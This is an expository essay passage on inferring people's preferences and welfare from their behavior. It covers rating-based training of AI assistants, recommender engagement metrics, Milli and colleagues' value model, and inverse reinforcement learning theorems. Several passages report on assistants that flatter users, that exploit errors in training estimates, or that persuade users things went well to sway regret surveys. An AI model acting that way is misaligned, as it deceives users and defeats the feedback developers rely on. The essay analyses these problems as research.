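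The programmer's rating meets Hausman's conditions for treating a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser. She is rating for her own purposes, she knows what the script did, and she probably judges it well. A stranger hired to compare two answers about a café may not know enough to meet these conditions, and the man who hopes to open the café may not judge the answers well enough.

The kind of task is only a rough guide to how well ratings measure help, though. A busy reader can tell at once whether a summary is clear, but she can't tell what it left out unless she reads the original, which she wanted to avoid. Code that runs today may fail next month on a file with an unusual name.

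The same answer can also help one person and fail another, depending on why they asked. About 69 percent of the conversations that Gebreegziabher and colleagues captured concerned homework and assignments. A student may rightly give five stars to a worked solution that gets her assignment in on time and still learn nothing from it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which relying on an assistant gave people a false sense of competence while their skills suffered, but also evidence that carefully designed help can support learning. An engineer who already understands the problem loses little by skipping the work. The student and the engineer could give the answer the same rating because it was correct and fast.

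### Training for the longer run

Developers no longer describe ratings as their only target. Sharma and colleagues write that training now often uses examples generated from written principles, such as a company's published rules for its assistant, but human feedback still plays a central role. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and treat problems of personality and behavior as reasons to block a launch. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but the retired man could have reported long-term satisfaction with his adviser.

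Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe a similar change in recommendation systems. Companies recognized that clicks were a poor guide to users' long-term interests and began to optimize for long-term value. In practice they mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back, but people also come back to things they can't give up. An assistant trained to retain users over a year could repeat the mistake on a longer timescale.

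Anderson and colleagues propose measuring what happens in people's lives instead. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. With the user's permission, the company could ask days or weeks later whether she regretted a decision or made progress toward a goal. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the facts, but a rater who sees one exchange at a time has no reason to mark it down.

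They describe three ways to turn this into a training target. The first, which needs the fewest resources, scores single answers for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second trains a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out. The third, which needs the most resources, compares whole conversations by their later results and favors those that left people with less regret.

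The first two would still train the assistant on estimates of an outcome, and training could exploit any errors in those estimates. Even the third has a weakness that hindsight feedback was meant to remove. If the assistant is still advising the person when the company asks about regret, it can influence her answer by persuading her that things went well. Liang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the assistant had said. A company could do something similar by recording whether she paid off the loan or finished the course, but no such record exists for many of the questions people bring to an assistant.

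Someone must also decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a therapist or mentor who says unwelcome things, and to a parent who refuses a child's request for candy. The parent is a poor model for advising adults. Suppose a 40-year-old nurse wants to leave a secure job to paint. An assistant trained to reduce regret might steer her toward the choice that most people regret less, even if she would rather fail as a painter than never try. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own may disempower the user, even with good intentions.

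Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by making the assistant's role depend on the user's consent. She would choose among a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks things through with her, and a *coach* that challenges her. The coach would briefly explain its objections, citing her stated goals and the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit those too.

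The coach, like the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, would let people guard in advance against what they expect to want later. But a person who thinks her assistant's praise is accurate has no reason to turn the coach on, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments found the flattering assistant about as objective as the critical one. Turning the coach on for her would protect her from flattery, but without the consent that was supposed to make the coach acceptable.

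## Inferring the mental state behind the behavior

Clicks, survey answers and later reports of regret are all records of what people do. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that developers should use such records to infer what is in people's minds, because that is usually what developers want to know.

### The argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. In most uses of behavioral data, the real goal is a mental state, such as what a user would prefer on reflection or what an expert really thinks.
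2. Behavior reflects that state imperfectly, because people act from haste, habit, temptation and fatigue.
3. More behavioral data improves the forecast of behavior, but it doesn't by itself improve the inference about the mental state.
4. Reaching the goal therefore takes a model of how minds produce behavior, which developers can run in reverse.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare inferring a mental state from behavior to the task of a submarine commander who has no window and can measure only how long a pulse of sound takes to return. She converts that time into distance using the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At an assumed 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after four seconds has covered 6,000 meters there and back, so she puts the object 3,000 meters away. If the water is colder than she thinks and the true speed is 1,450, the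 object is only 2,900 meters away. A thousand more pulses would give her a better measurement of the time, but her estimate would still be 100 meters off.

A commuter plays a game on his phone most mornings, either because he enjoys it or because he can't stop. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and he would play nine mornings in ten under either one. After a hundred mornings, a company can predict very well whether he will play tomorrow, but the explanations are still equally likely. Then he accepts an offer on his phone to limit the game to ten minutes a day. If 60 percent of people who can't stop would accept, but only 10 percent of people who enjoy the game would, the chance that he can't stop rises from 50 to 86 percent.

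In the notation of the opening section, this calculation uses the rule that P(*M* | *C*) is proportional to P(*C* | *M*) × P(*M*). The 60 and 10 percent are values of P(*C* | *M*), the model of how a mind produces behavior, and don't appear in this man's record of play. *MindZero* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to infer users' beliefs and goals from their actions, so that an assistant can offer help without being asked. It notes that the calculation can become intractable because there is no limit to the beliefs and goals a person might have.

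The sonar comparison slightly overstates how well psychologists can test their theories of preference. Physicists could check the speed of sound over distances they had measured in other ways, but nobody has an independent measurement of a preference to check a theory against.

### Search results and tired radiologists

Search engines are the clearest case of successfully inferring preferences from behavior. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would suit them better, which is called position bias. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. When students clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges preferred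 it, but chose the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where the judges preferred that one. For another group, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results, and students still mostly clicked on whichever came first. These numbers are small and come from a part of the study with 22 students.

Counting clicks alone would make the first result look best, partly because its position attracts clicks. The researchers instead compared each click with the results above it that the student had skipped. If she clicked on the third result and not the second, they inferred that the third looked more relevant to her. This inference makes sense only if she saw the second result before skipping it. Eye-tracking showed that students usually had, which click logs alone could not have shown. In the study's first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 81 percent of the time, while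 the judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues attribute position bias to people stopping at the first acceptable result. Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at the top two results about equally often, and concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking. The correction works under either explanation, so even partial knowledge of searchers' minds was useful.

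Kleinberg and colleagues find the same gap between behavior and mental state in expert work. Developers usually automate the reading of X-rays by training a system to predict radiologists' diagnoses. But the diagnosis a radiologist gives at the end of a long shift may differ from her expert opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift, and say that developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. A system trained on her reports will learn the mistakes she makes when tired. If the developers then test it against more of her reports, they will score those mistakes as correct.

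The evidence on fatigue is mixed, though. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a study in which trainees on long shifts made major misreadings in 2 percent of cases during the last two hours, compared with 1 percent earlier. They also describe a trial of more than a million women in English breast screening, which found no sign that readers missed more cancers as they worked through a batch of about 35 mammograms. Readers called back fewer women later in the batch, so their later judgments may have been slightly better. A developer who assumed that the earliest readings were the most accurate could have made the system worse.

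It can even be unclear whether a lapse is an error. As an example of what an algorithm would learn from experts, Kleinberg and colleagues cite radiologists who failed to notice a gorilla that researchers had inserted into an image. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They attribute this to expertise, since analysts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them match the prints. A developer who wants to separate an expert's skill from her mistakes has to know why she overlooked something, and a record of what she overlooked doesn't show that.

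### Working back from behavior

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no formal techniques that combined psychology and machine learning to solve such problems, but they suggested where to start.

Developers can compare more automatic behaviors with less automatic ones. Clicking on an article, for example, takes less thought than reading it to the end. If people click on gardening articles and finish them, clicks are probably a fair guide to what gardeners want. If they click on celebrity scandals and leave within seconds, developers know they need better evidence than clicks of whether people want to read about scandals.

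Developers could also give slower behaviors more weight, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a less biased behavior can still be biased. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of automaticity, likes score 8 and favor the user's own ethnic group by 12 percentage points, while comments score 4 and favor it by 6. A straight line through those two points reaches zero bias at zero automaticity. But the actual relationship might level off, so that even a fully deliberate choice would favor the group by 5 percentage points. If nothing in the data is fully deliberate, developers need a theory of how haste produces bias to decide which pattern is right. Slower behaviors can also be poor evidence of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that commenting may be relatively deliberate, but in the study of values on X, replies had almost no relation to what users cared about.

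Economists already have a theory of this kind for impatience. In one example, a person prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow, but $10 next Sunday to $5 next Saturday. Economists can model this by multiplying the value of anything that isn't immediate by a factor β. If β is 0.4, and ordinary discounting is small enough to ignore, tomorrow's $10 counts as $4, which is less than $5 now. Next week's amounts count as $2 and $4, so she waits for the larger one. Once an economist has estimated β from her choices, he can set it to 1 and calculate what she would choose if she gave the present no extra weight.

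Surveys can fill some of the gaps in theory. A company can survey a sample of users to learn how their behavior relates to what they say they want, as Meta did with Reels, and apply the result to similar users it didn't survey. This works only while that relationship stays stable, so what a company learns from students in August may not hold during exams.

The best inference will often be a range, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to the interval statisticians put around an estimate. A grocery service might put the chance that a customer would want more milk, on reflection, between 0.90 and 0.99, and the chance that she would want a second cake between 0.2 and 0.7, so it could send the milk and ask her about the cake.

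Inferring what a user wants from what she does is different from balancing several objectives, which engineers have long known how to do. A route planner can trade driving time against fuel because it has figures for both. The formula X published similarly trades likes against replies and reports, but none of the fifteen predicted acts it weighs measures what the user would want on reflection. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the engineers have evidence of how each act relates to what she would want.

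### Value as a hidden variable

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a way to get that evidence and applied it to Twitter notifications. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden variable *V* (1 if she does, 0 if she doesn't) and try to estimate P(*V* = 1 | behaviors). To do this, they choose an *anchor*, one behavior whose relation to value they fix in advance. Their anchor is pressing the "See less often" button, and they assume that nobody presses it on a notification she values.

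An invented example shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviors. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and the designers assume that users value half of them. Users press "See less often" on 50. By assumption, all 50 are among the 500 that users don't value, so users press the button on a tenth of the notifications they don't value. Suppose users also repost 50 notifications and press the button on 3 of those. At the same one-in-ten rate, 3 presses imply that users didn't value 30 of the reposted notifications and did value the other 20. A repost would then indicate value only 40 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent assumed for all notifications.

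That result is implausible, and Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem with the real data. They found that it arose because people are more likely to press the button after clicking, probably because they need to see a tweet before judging it. Suppose users clicked on 250 of the 1,000 notifications, and 30 of the 50 presses came after a click. To estimate how many of those 250 clicks were on notifications that users didn't value, the researchers used notifications sent at random, which they assumed had no value to the user. If users clicked on 20 percent of the random notifications, they would also have clicked on 100 of the 500 unvalued ones. The 30 presses came from those 100, so the rate after a click is three in ten. Since people repost only after clicking, 3 presses on reposted notifications now imply that 10 were unvalued, and that users valued 80 percent of the notifications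 they reposted.

The table shows some estimates, based on three days of data, of the probability that a user valued a notification given a single behavior.

| Behavior | Ignoring the effect of clicks on the button | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

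The model also learned combinations that a fixed set of weights can't express. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen (0.91), but weak evidence if she had clicked on it while already in the app (0.64).

The researchers judged the model mainly by whether its estimates looked reasonable, for example whether a like counted for more than a click. They call this only one of five kinds of evidence, and also suggest checking the estimates against surveys and watching whether users complain or leave. The estimates depend, too, on the assumption about random notifications. In the invented example, if users valued a fifth of them, the share of clicks indicating value would rise from 60 to 67 percent.

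The high figure for replies depends heavily on the anchor. Someone who replies in anger, because she enjoys arguing or can't leave an argument alone, has no reason to press "See less often". The model will count that notification as valued, since value here means little more than not wanting fewer notifications like it.

### Objections

Behavior is sometimes all that matters. A baker deciding how many loaves to make needs to know how many people will buy one, not what they would think of the purchase on reflection. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* recommends that self-driving cars infer pedestrians' mental states, but the purpose is to predict what they will do. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a company interested only in engagement has no inversion problem. They also suggest that inversion problems may be much more common than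 pure prediction problems. That seems doubtful, given how many bakeries, bus companies and grid operators rely on forecasts of demand. The claim is more plausible for companies that promise customers something they will like.

In other tasks, the goal is a fact outside the mind of the person whose behavior supplies the data. If that fact can be measured, measuring it is easier than reconstructing the person's opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a robot baseball umpire that learns from human umpires and picks up their rounded strike zone instead of the rulebook's rectangle. The league could measure the rectangle directly. Similarly, in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a system on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the severity that radiologists saw. Radiologists'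 grades explained 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the system's predictions explained 43 percent.

The claim that behavior reflects the mind imperfectly assumes some mental state that behavior should match, and the person's considered judgment may be the wrong one to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had practice in a predictable setting. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a system that learned only from her considered reasons would miss this. In the example about money, the economist who sets β to 1 has decided that the impatient self is mistaken, but none of the person's choices show this. Infante and colleagues' cafeteria customer, who is drawn to whichever dish is in front, may have no settled preference to infer.

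Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that they need only a better guide than clicks, and that people often do side with their considered judgment over their impulses. When someone sets a limit on her phone use, a company can help her keep to it without deciding which of the two reflects her real self. The reply is weaker when she has expressed no such wish.

Answering a survey is also behavior, so a model trained on survey answers predicts answers, which may not reflect what a person wants. She may say she was glad to have watched a documentary because she thinks she should be. But some behaviors are much better evidence than others, and measures with different flaws can check one another. If a user finishes a documentary, says she was glad she watched it and looks for the sequel a week later, vanity would explain what she said but is unlikely to explain the search. Interpreting a survey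 still requires a model, with assumptions about how a person's answers relate to her wishes, and this supports the argument's conclusion more than it weakens it.

Even if inferring mental states is necessary for serving people, it may be unwelcome. To correct the bias found in the Facebook audit, Kleinberg and colleagues propose that the company collect the race or religion of the friends who post, which many users would rather keep private. Companies outside social media are also interested in such methods. Groups at the bank JPMorgan Chase prepared *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), which concerns web browsing. If a bank could tell that a customer reading about loans was frightened and not just curious, it could offer her free debt advice, or an expensive loan when she was least able to refuse.

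A company can manipulate people without a theory of their minds, as the experiments with simulated users showed, so refusing to infer mental states would not prevent the harm. The company could still limit what it infers. The "See less often" button is less intrusive than guessing at a user's fears from her browsing, because she decides when to press it and knows roughly what it means. But it also reveals less, and the people who most need help may never press it.

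### From considered preference to welfare

Suppose a company overcame all of these difficulties and learned exactly what each user would choose after deliberating. But Kleinberg and colleagues also speak of improving her well-being, which requires the further premise that what a person wants on reflection is good for her.

Deliberation removes haste and temptation, but it doesn't supply missing facts. The retired man whose adviser is losing his savings could think calmly for a week and still choose her again. A company could instead try to work out what he would want if he knew everything relevant. But his behavior would be poor evidence of that, because he has never acted on the facts he is missing. The company would need to examine his accounts, and then it could just tell him about the losses.

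Even a fully informed preference may not match a person's interests. The nurse who stays for a second shift is one example. Another is a woman who grew up being told that her plans didn't matter. She may calmly want very little for herself and understand what she is giving up. Many desire theorists would say that getting what she wants is good for her. An objective-list theorist might say that she is missing friendship or knowledge, and a hedonist would ask how her days feel.

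The radiologist's rested opinion has a similar limit, since she may miss a tumor even on her best day. Developers can wait to see which patients turn out to have cancer and train the system on that, but no comparable test will show whether the woman's modest life was good for her. To infer what is good for her from what she wants, a company would have to rely on a theory of welfare that she might reasonably reject.

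## Why perfect prediction leaves a person's goals open

When the commuter accepted a ten-minute limit on his game, the company could infer that he probably couldn't stop playing. It could infer this only because it already had figures for how often different kinds of people accept such offers. Without those figures, even a perfect forecast of everything he will ever do wouldn't show what he wants, and there is a mathematical proof of this.

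### Identification

Some questions can't be answered with a given kind of data, however much of it anyone collects. Someone who weighs two sealed boxes together, never separately, can learn that they total ten kilograms. The boxes could weigh five kilograms each, or nine and one, and repeating the weighing won't show which. Statisticians say that such data don't *identify* the weight of either box, because no amount of them could single out one answer. Session lengths had the same limitation in the two-system model, because swapping *p* and *q* left them unchanged.

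*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out goals from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and a program learns the behavior that gets the most reward. In the inverse task, researchers start with the behavior and infer the reward. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

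Some researchers only want to copy a skill such as driving. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the reward inferred from a driver's behavior then needn't match the driver's real aims, as long as it produces a good copy. But a system that stocks a pantry to serve its owner's goals has to infer those goals correctly.

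Even if a person is perfectly rational, observers can't fully determine her goals from her choices. Doubling all her rewards, or adding the same amount to each, would change neither her choices nor her ranking of the options, so this ambiguity is harmless. Observers can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching her in enough different situations, but only if they know how rational she is.

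### One habit, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The *reward*, *R*, represents her goals by giving a value to each action she could take in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns those goals into actions, and it includes all her skills, bad habits and blind spots. (This is not the *p* that measured how compulsive a video was.) Her *policy*, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit her if *p*(*R*) = π. Together, *p* and *R* spell out what the opening section called *M*.

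Take a woman who eats a bag of chips every evening. Let going without be worth 0 to her. At least three accounts fit what she does:

| Planner | Value of the chips to her | How she chooses | What she does | Advice that serves her goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1 | Takes the option worth most | Eats them | Keep buying chips |
| Contrary | −1 | Takes the option worth least | Eats them | Stop buying chips |
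| Weak-willed | −1 | Adds 2 to any snack within reach, then takes the higher number | Eats them | Stop buying chips |

The forecast that she will eat the chips is right every evening under all three accounts, but a pantry that acted on the wrong account would do the opposite of what she wants.

Watching her in a new situation can rule out a particular version of an account, but someone can always revise the account to fit. Suppose someone moves the chips to the garage and she doesn't fetch them. The weak-willed account predicted this, because the chips are no longer within reach. But if she is a flawless planner, she may think that chips aren't worth a walk in the cold. If she is a contrary planner, who denies herself everything she values, she would need stranger tastes, such as a love of walking to the garage.

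### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that behavior. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the goals and always produces the behavior. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching longer would add no information.

A helper that doesn't know a person's goals can serve her badly. Suppose a pantry can stock only chips or only fruit, and its owner values one at 1 and the other at −1, but the helper doesn't know which. Stocking the wrong one leaves her 2 short of the best result. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 short on average, whichever she prefers, and any other odds would increase the average shortfall for one of the two possible preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Tom Everitt and others, which shows that whatever a helper does, there are some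 goals for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is called Occam's razor. To make it exact, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then build three absurd accounts directly from a person's behavior:

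- Her planner ignores goals and always does what she does, and she has no goals.
- Her planner takes whatever has the highest value at that moment, and she values whatever she in fact does at 1 and everything else at 0.
- Her planner takes whatever has the lowest value, and she values whatever she in fact does at −1 and everything else at 0.

These are so simple because they can be built with little extra code from any account that fits her, however insightful. Suppose that account's program is 10,000 characters long. Running its planner on its reward produces her behavior, so a program for her behavior needs at most those 10,000 characters and a short instruction, say 50 more. Another short instruction turns the behavior into any of the absurd accounts, so each needs at most about 10,100 characters. The same reasoning applies to the simplest account that fits her, so the absurd ones are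 always nearly as simple.

Occam's razor also doesn't separate a sensible account of a person's choices from its reverse. If a planner and a reward together fit her choices, the opposite planner and the opposite reward fit them equally well, and the reversed account is only two minus signs longer. A helper that used the reversed account would work against everything she wanted.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character long. Occam's razor also fails with other measures of simplicity. If the measure counts how long the program takes to run, the absurd accounts remain just as simple after a small change to how planners read rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd accounts above, but others meet that requirement.

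Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to contain the details of human error. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might not favor the absurd accounts, but it still wouldn't distinguish the sensible one from its reverse.

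### Assuming that people are roughly competent

Nobody believes in the contrary planner, so an analyst could rule her out by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Most work in the field does this, usually by assuming that people choose better options more often, with some random slips. The formula that was used to turn raters' picks into scores for AI answers is based on the same assumption, applied to two options.

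This assumption rules out the contrary planner but not the weak-willed one, who is an ordinary human being. It also makes it hard to conclude that the woman is weak-willed, because if she eats the chips on eight evenings out of ten, the formula implies that she values them more than going without. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier result that the assumption leads to the right advice only for people who choose the best option more often than any other, which someone with a bad habit does not do.

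Psychology can supply better assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Random slips can't explain the direction of his error. He may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Psychologists know that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, which favors the first explanation. An analyst who assumed instead that he cared too much about immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing at night.

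Knowing what type of error someone makes can even make their goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can head for one of two rewards near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and goes toward the larger one, revealing her preference.

Sometimes behavior counts against a set of assumptions. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver with limited attention, then tried to explain them as the trips of a driver who noticed everything, adjusting her rewards, randomness and patience to fit. In the scenario they chose, no setting reproduced what she did. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which allows any reward, including one for making exactly the turns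 she made. But it shows that data can test explanations once someone has limited what people may plausibly want.

Psychologists could confirm the student's error with a calendar because he had predicted a date, but a calendar can't show whether the woman's craving at nine or her resolution at noon expresses her real goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises that settle such questions *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Bernheim and Rangel similarly conceded that an analyst has to decide which choices to count.

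### Listening to her, or looking inside

Asking the woman doesn't by itself settle what her goals are. If she says she wishes she ate fewer chips, most of us would believe her and drop the flawless account. But her answers are behavior too, like replies to a survey, so a complete policy already includes them, and the absurd accounts fit them as well as they fit her snacking. Her words are evidence about her goals only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say.

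That assumption is modest, but it supports many conclusions because it applies to millions of people and almost any subject. Treating regret or calm choices as evidence of a person's goals requires further assumptions, such as that people judge their evenings better the next morning or that hunger distorts judgment. These are often reasonable, but more records of what people do can't refute someone who rejects them.

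Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. She would call in either case, though the first goal requires her to win the hand and the second requires her to lose it.

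If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, provided that the part labeled as an estimate of her chance of winning really is one. A brain has no such labels, and working out what its parts represent raises the same problem of interpretation again.

### Learning people's errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn what errors a person makes, so that researchers wouldn't have to assume them. They simulated people moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. They trained a neural network to infer both how each simulated person planned and what that person wanted.

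The researchers gave the program some help. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. In one version they also told the program the person's goals in some of the mazes, and in another they started it off with a nearly rational planner. They then measured how well each version predicted moves in new mazes with the walls rearranged, and how much of the available reward a helper would earn by pursuing the inferred goals. For a person who planned perfectly, the results were:

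| Assumption about the person | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the same way in every maze | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, and starts out nearly rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| The same, and some of her goals are known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Plans flawlessly, using an exact planning model | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The version with the fewest assumptions was the best forecaster and learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. It also predicted best for every other type of simulated person, and its inferred goals were as poor each time. The exact model was the worst forecaster but inferred the goals almost perfectly. (Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, so no method could predict every move.)

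The exact model did well because its assumption was true. When the simulated person planned correctly but made random slips, a helper using that model earned only 8.7 percent of the possible reward. Averaged over all twelve types of person, the program did best when it was told some of the goals, earning 89.5 percent. The same neural network earned 67 percent when it assumed a perfect planner. Learning people's errors can therefore work better than assuming the wrong ones, at least for simulated people in mazes, but only if the program also has some guidance that doesn't come from the behavior.

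Schwarzer and colleagues take the approach with known goals further by skipping the planner and training a system directly on examples of behavior paired with the goals behind it. The system did nearly as well as possible on a version of Shah and colleagues' test, and in simulated robot tasks it could learn even from very poor demonstrations. The examples must come from the same kinds of people and behavior as the cases it is later applied to, and someone has to know the goals in advance. A researcher can arrange that by telling volunteers which object to move, but nobody has a verified record of what people wanted from their evening snacks.

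### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people plan will be at least a little wrong, and Skalse and Abate show that small mistakes can lead to large errors about people's goals. Under the standard models, two very different sets of goals can lead to almost the same behavior, so a slight misreading of the behavior can point to the wrong set. Slight errors about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions cause, can also lead to the wrong goals.

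Suppose a man values $100 next year at $95 today. Borrowing $95 now and repaying $100 next year makes no difference to him, but the lender offers a free pen, so he accepts. An analyst who assumes that he values next year's $100 at $96 thinks the loan costs him a dollar, and infers that the pen is worth at least a dollar to him. If he borrows $95,000 on the same terms, again with a free pen, the analyst infers that the pen is worth at least $1,000.

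Some mistakes matter much less. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst who is wrong only about how often people slip at random will still rank their goals correctly, because the mistake only rescales the values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss from such a mistake. The limit grows with the square of the mistake, so it is a quarter as large for an assumption that is off by 10 percent as for one that is off by 20 percent. Neither result applies to the woman and her chips, because a nightly habit isn't a random slip.

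Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a tiny mistake in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred goals, but their proof relies on a person who behaves oddly in exactly the situations the analyst observed. If people respond to changes in their goals in a regular way, the possible error shrinks in step with the mistake. A regular response means, roughly, that making chocolate more attractive never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

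The researchers also tested this with ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed they were expert pilots could mistake where they were trying to land. The researchers' estimates of the target improved as they made their assumptions about the players more realistic.

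Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can treat opposite goals as close if both are weak. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of goals fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of the three planners. Hong and colleagues' result is useful to someone who has already ruled out the wrong kinds of planner and wants to refine the right one. Skalse and Abate's results concern what an analyst can guarantee, and don't show how often serious errors occur in practice.

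Most of this work also treats a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and infers the goals of someone who is still learning. Such people are common. For example, the meals someone makes in their first month of cooking for themselves are poor evidence of what they like to eat.

### How people read one another

The theorem covers only what follows from behavior and a preference for simplicity. It doesn't show that the woman has no goals, or that the contrary account is as believable as the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call it "no reason for despair" and hope that a few further assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer a person's goals.

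People constantly infer goals from behavior by assuming that others are trying to succeed, and they start young. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* describes an experiment in which an adult was writing when the marker rolled off the table, apparently without the adult noticing. As the adult searched in the wrong places, children between 12 and 18 months old pointed to the marker or fetched it. Someone who wanted not to find the marker would also search in the wrong places, but the children seem to have assumed that the adult wanted to find it.

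Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind and can't have learned them only by observing behavior. Upbringing still matters, since children whose parents often talk about thoughts and feelings learn to read other people earlier. But a child already needs some assumptions to understand what her parents mean.

People only partly agree on how to interpret behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Most people would agree that the adult wanted the marker, but they would agree less about the woman. Her brother may think she is enjoying herself while her doctor thinks she can't stop, even if both can predict exactly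 what she will eat tonight.

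## Whether accurate choice prediction requires a model of a person's reasons

The brother and the doctor disagree about why the woman eats chips, but they can make the same prediction about tonight because tonight is like every other night. If she started taking a drug that suppresses cravings, the doctor would expect her to leave the chips alone, and the brother would expect her to keep eating them.

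A person's reasons for a choice are the considerations she acts on, usually something she wants and a belief about how to get it. In the notation of the opening section, they are part of *M*. Someone who says that good prediction requires understanding a person's reasons may be claiming any of three things:

- Forecasters need the reasons to be accurate in situations like those they have already seen.
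- Forecasters need the reasons to stay accurate when situations change.
- Forecasters need the reasons to say why the person chose as she did.

People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another. For example, a record of accurate forecasts in familiar situations is weak evidence of how well the forecaster would predict choices in new ones.

### One forecast for two tea drinkers

Ruth and Victor each bought a box of green tea in 45 of the last 50 weeks. Ruth loves the taste. Victor dislikes it, but his doctor told him the tea would be good for his heart. A shop that records only purchases gives each of them a 0.9 probability of buying a box next week. That is about right for both, and knowing their reasons wouldn't improve either forecast.

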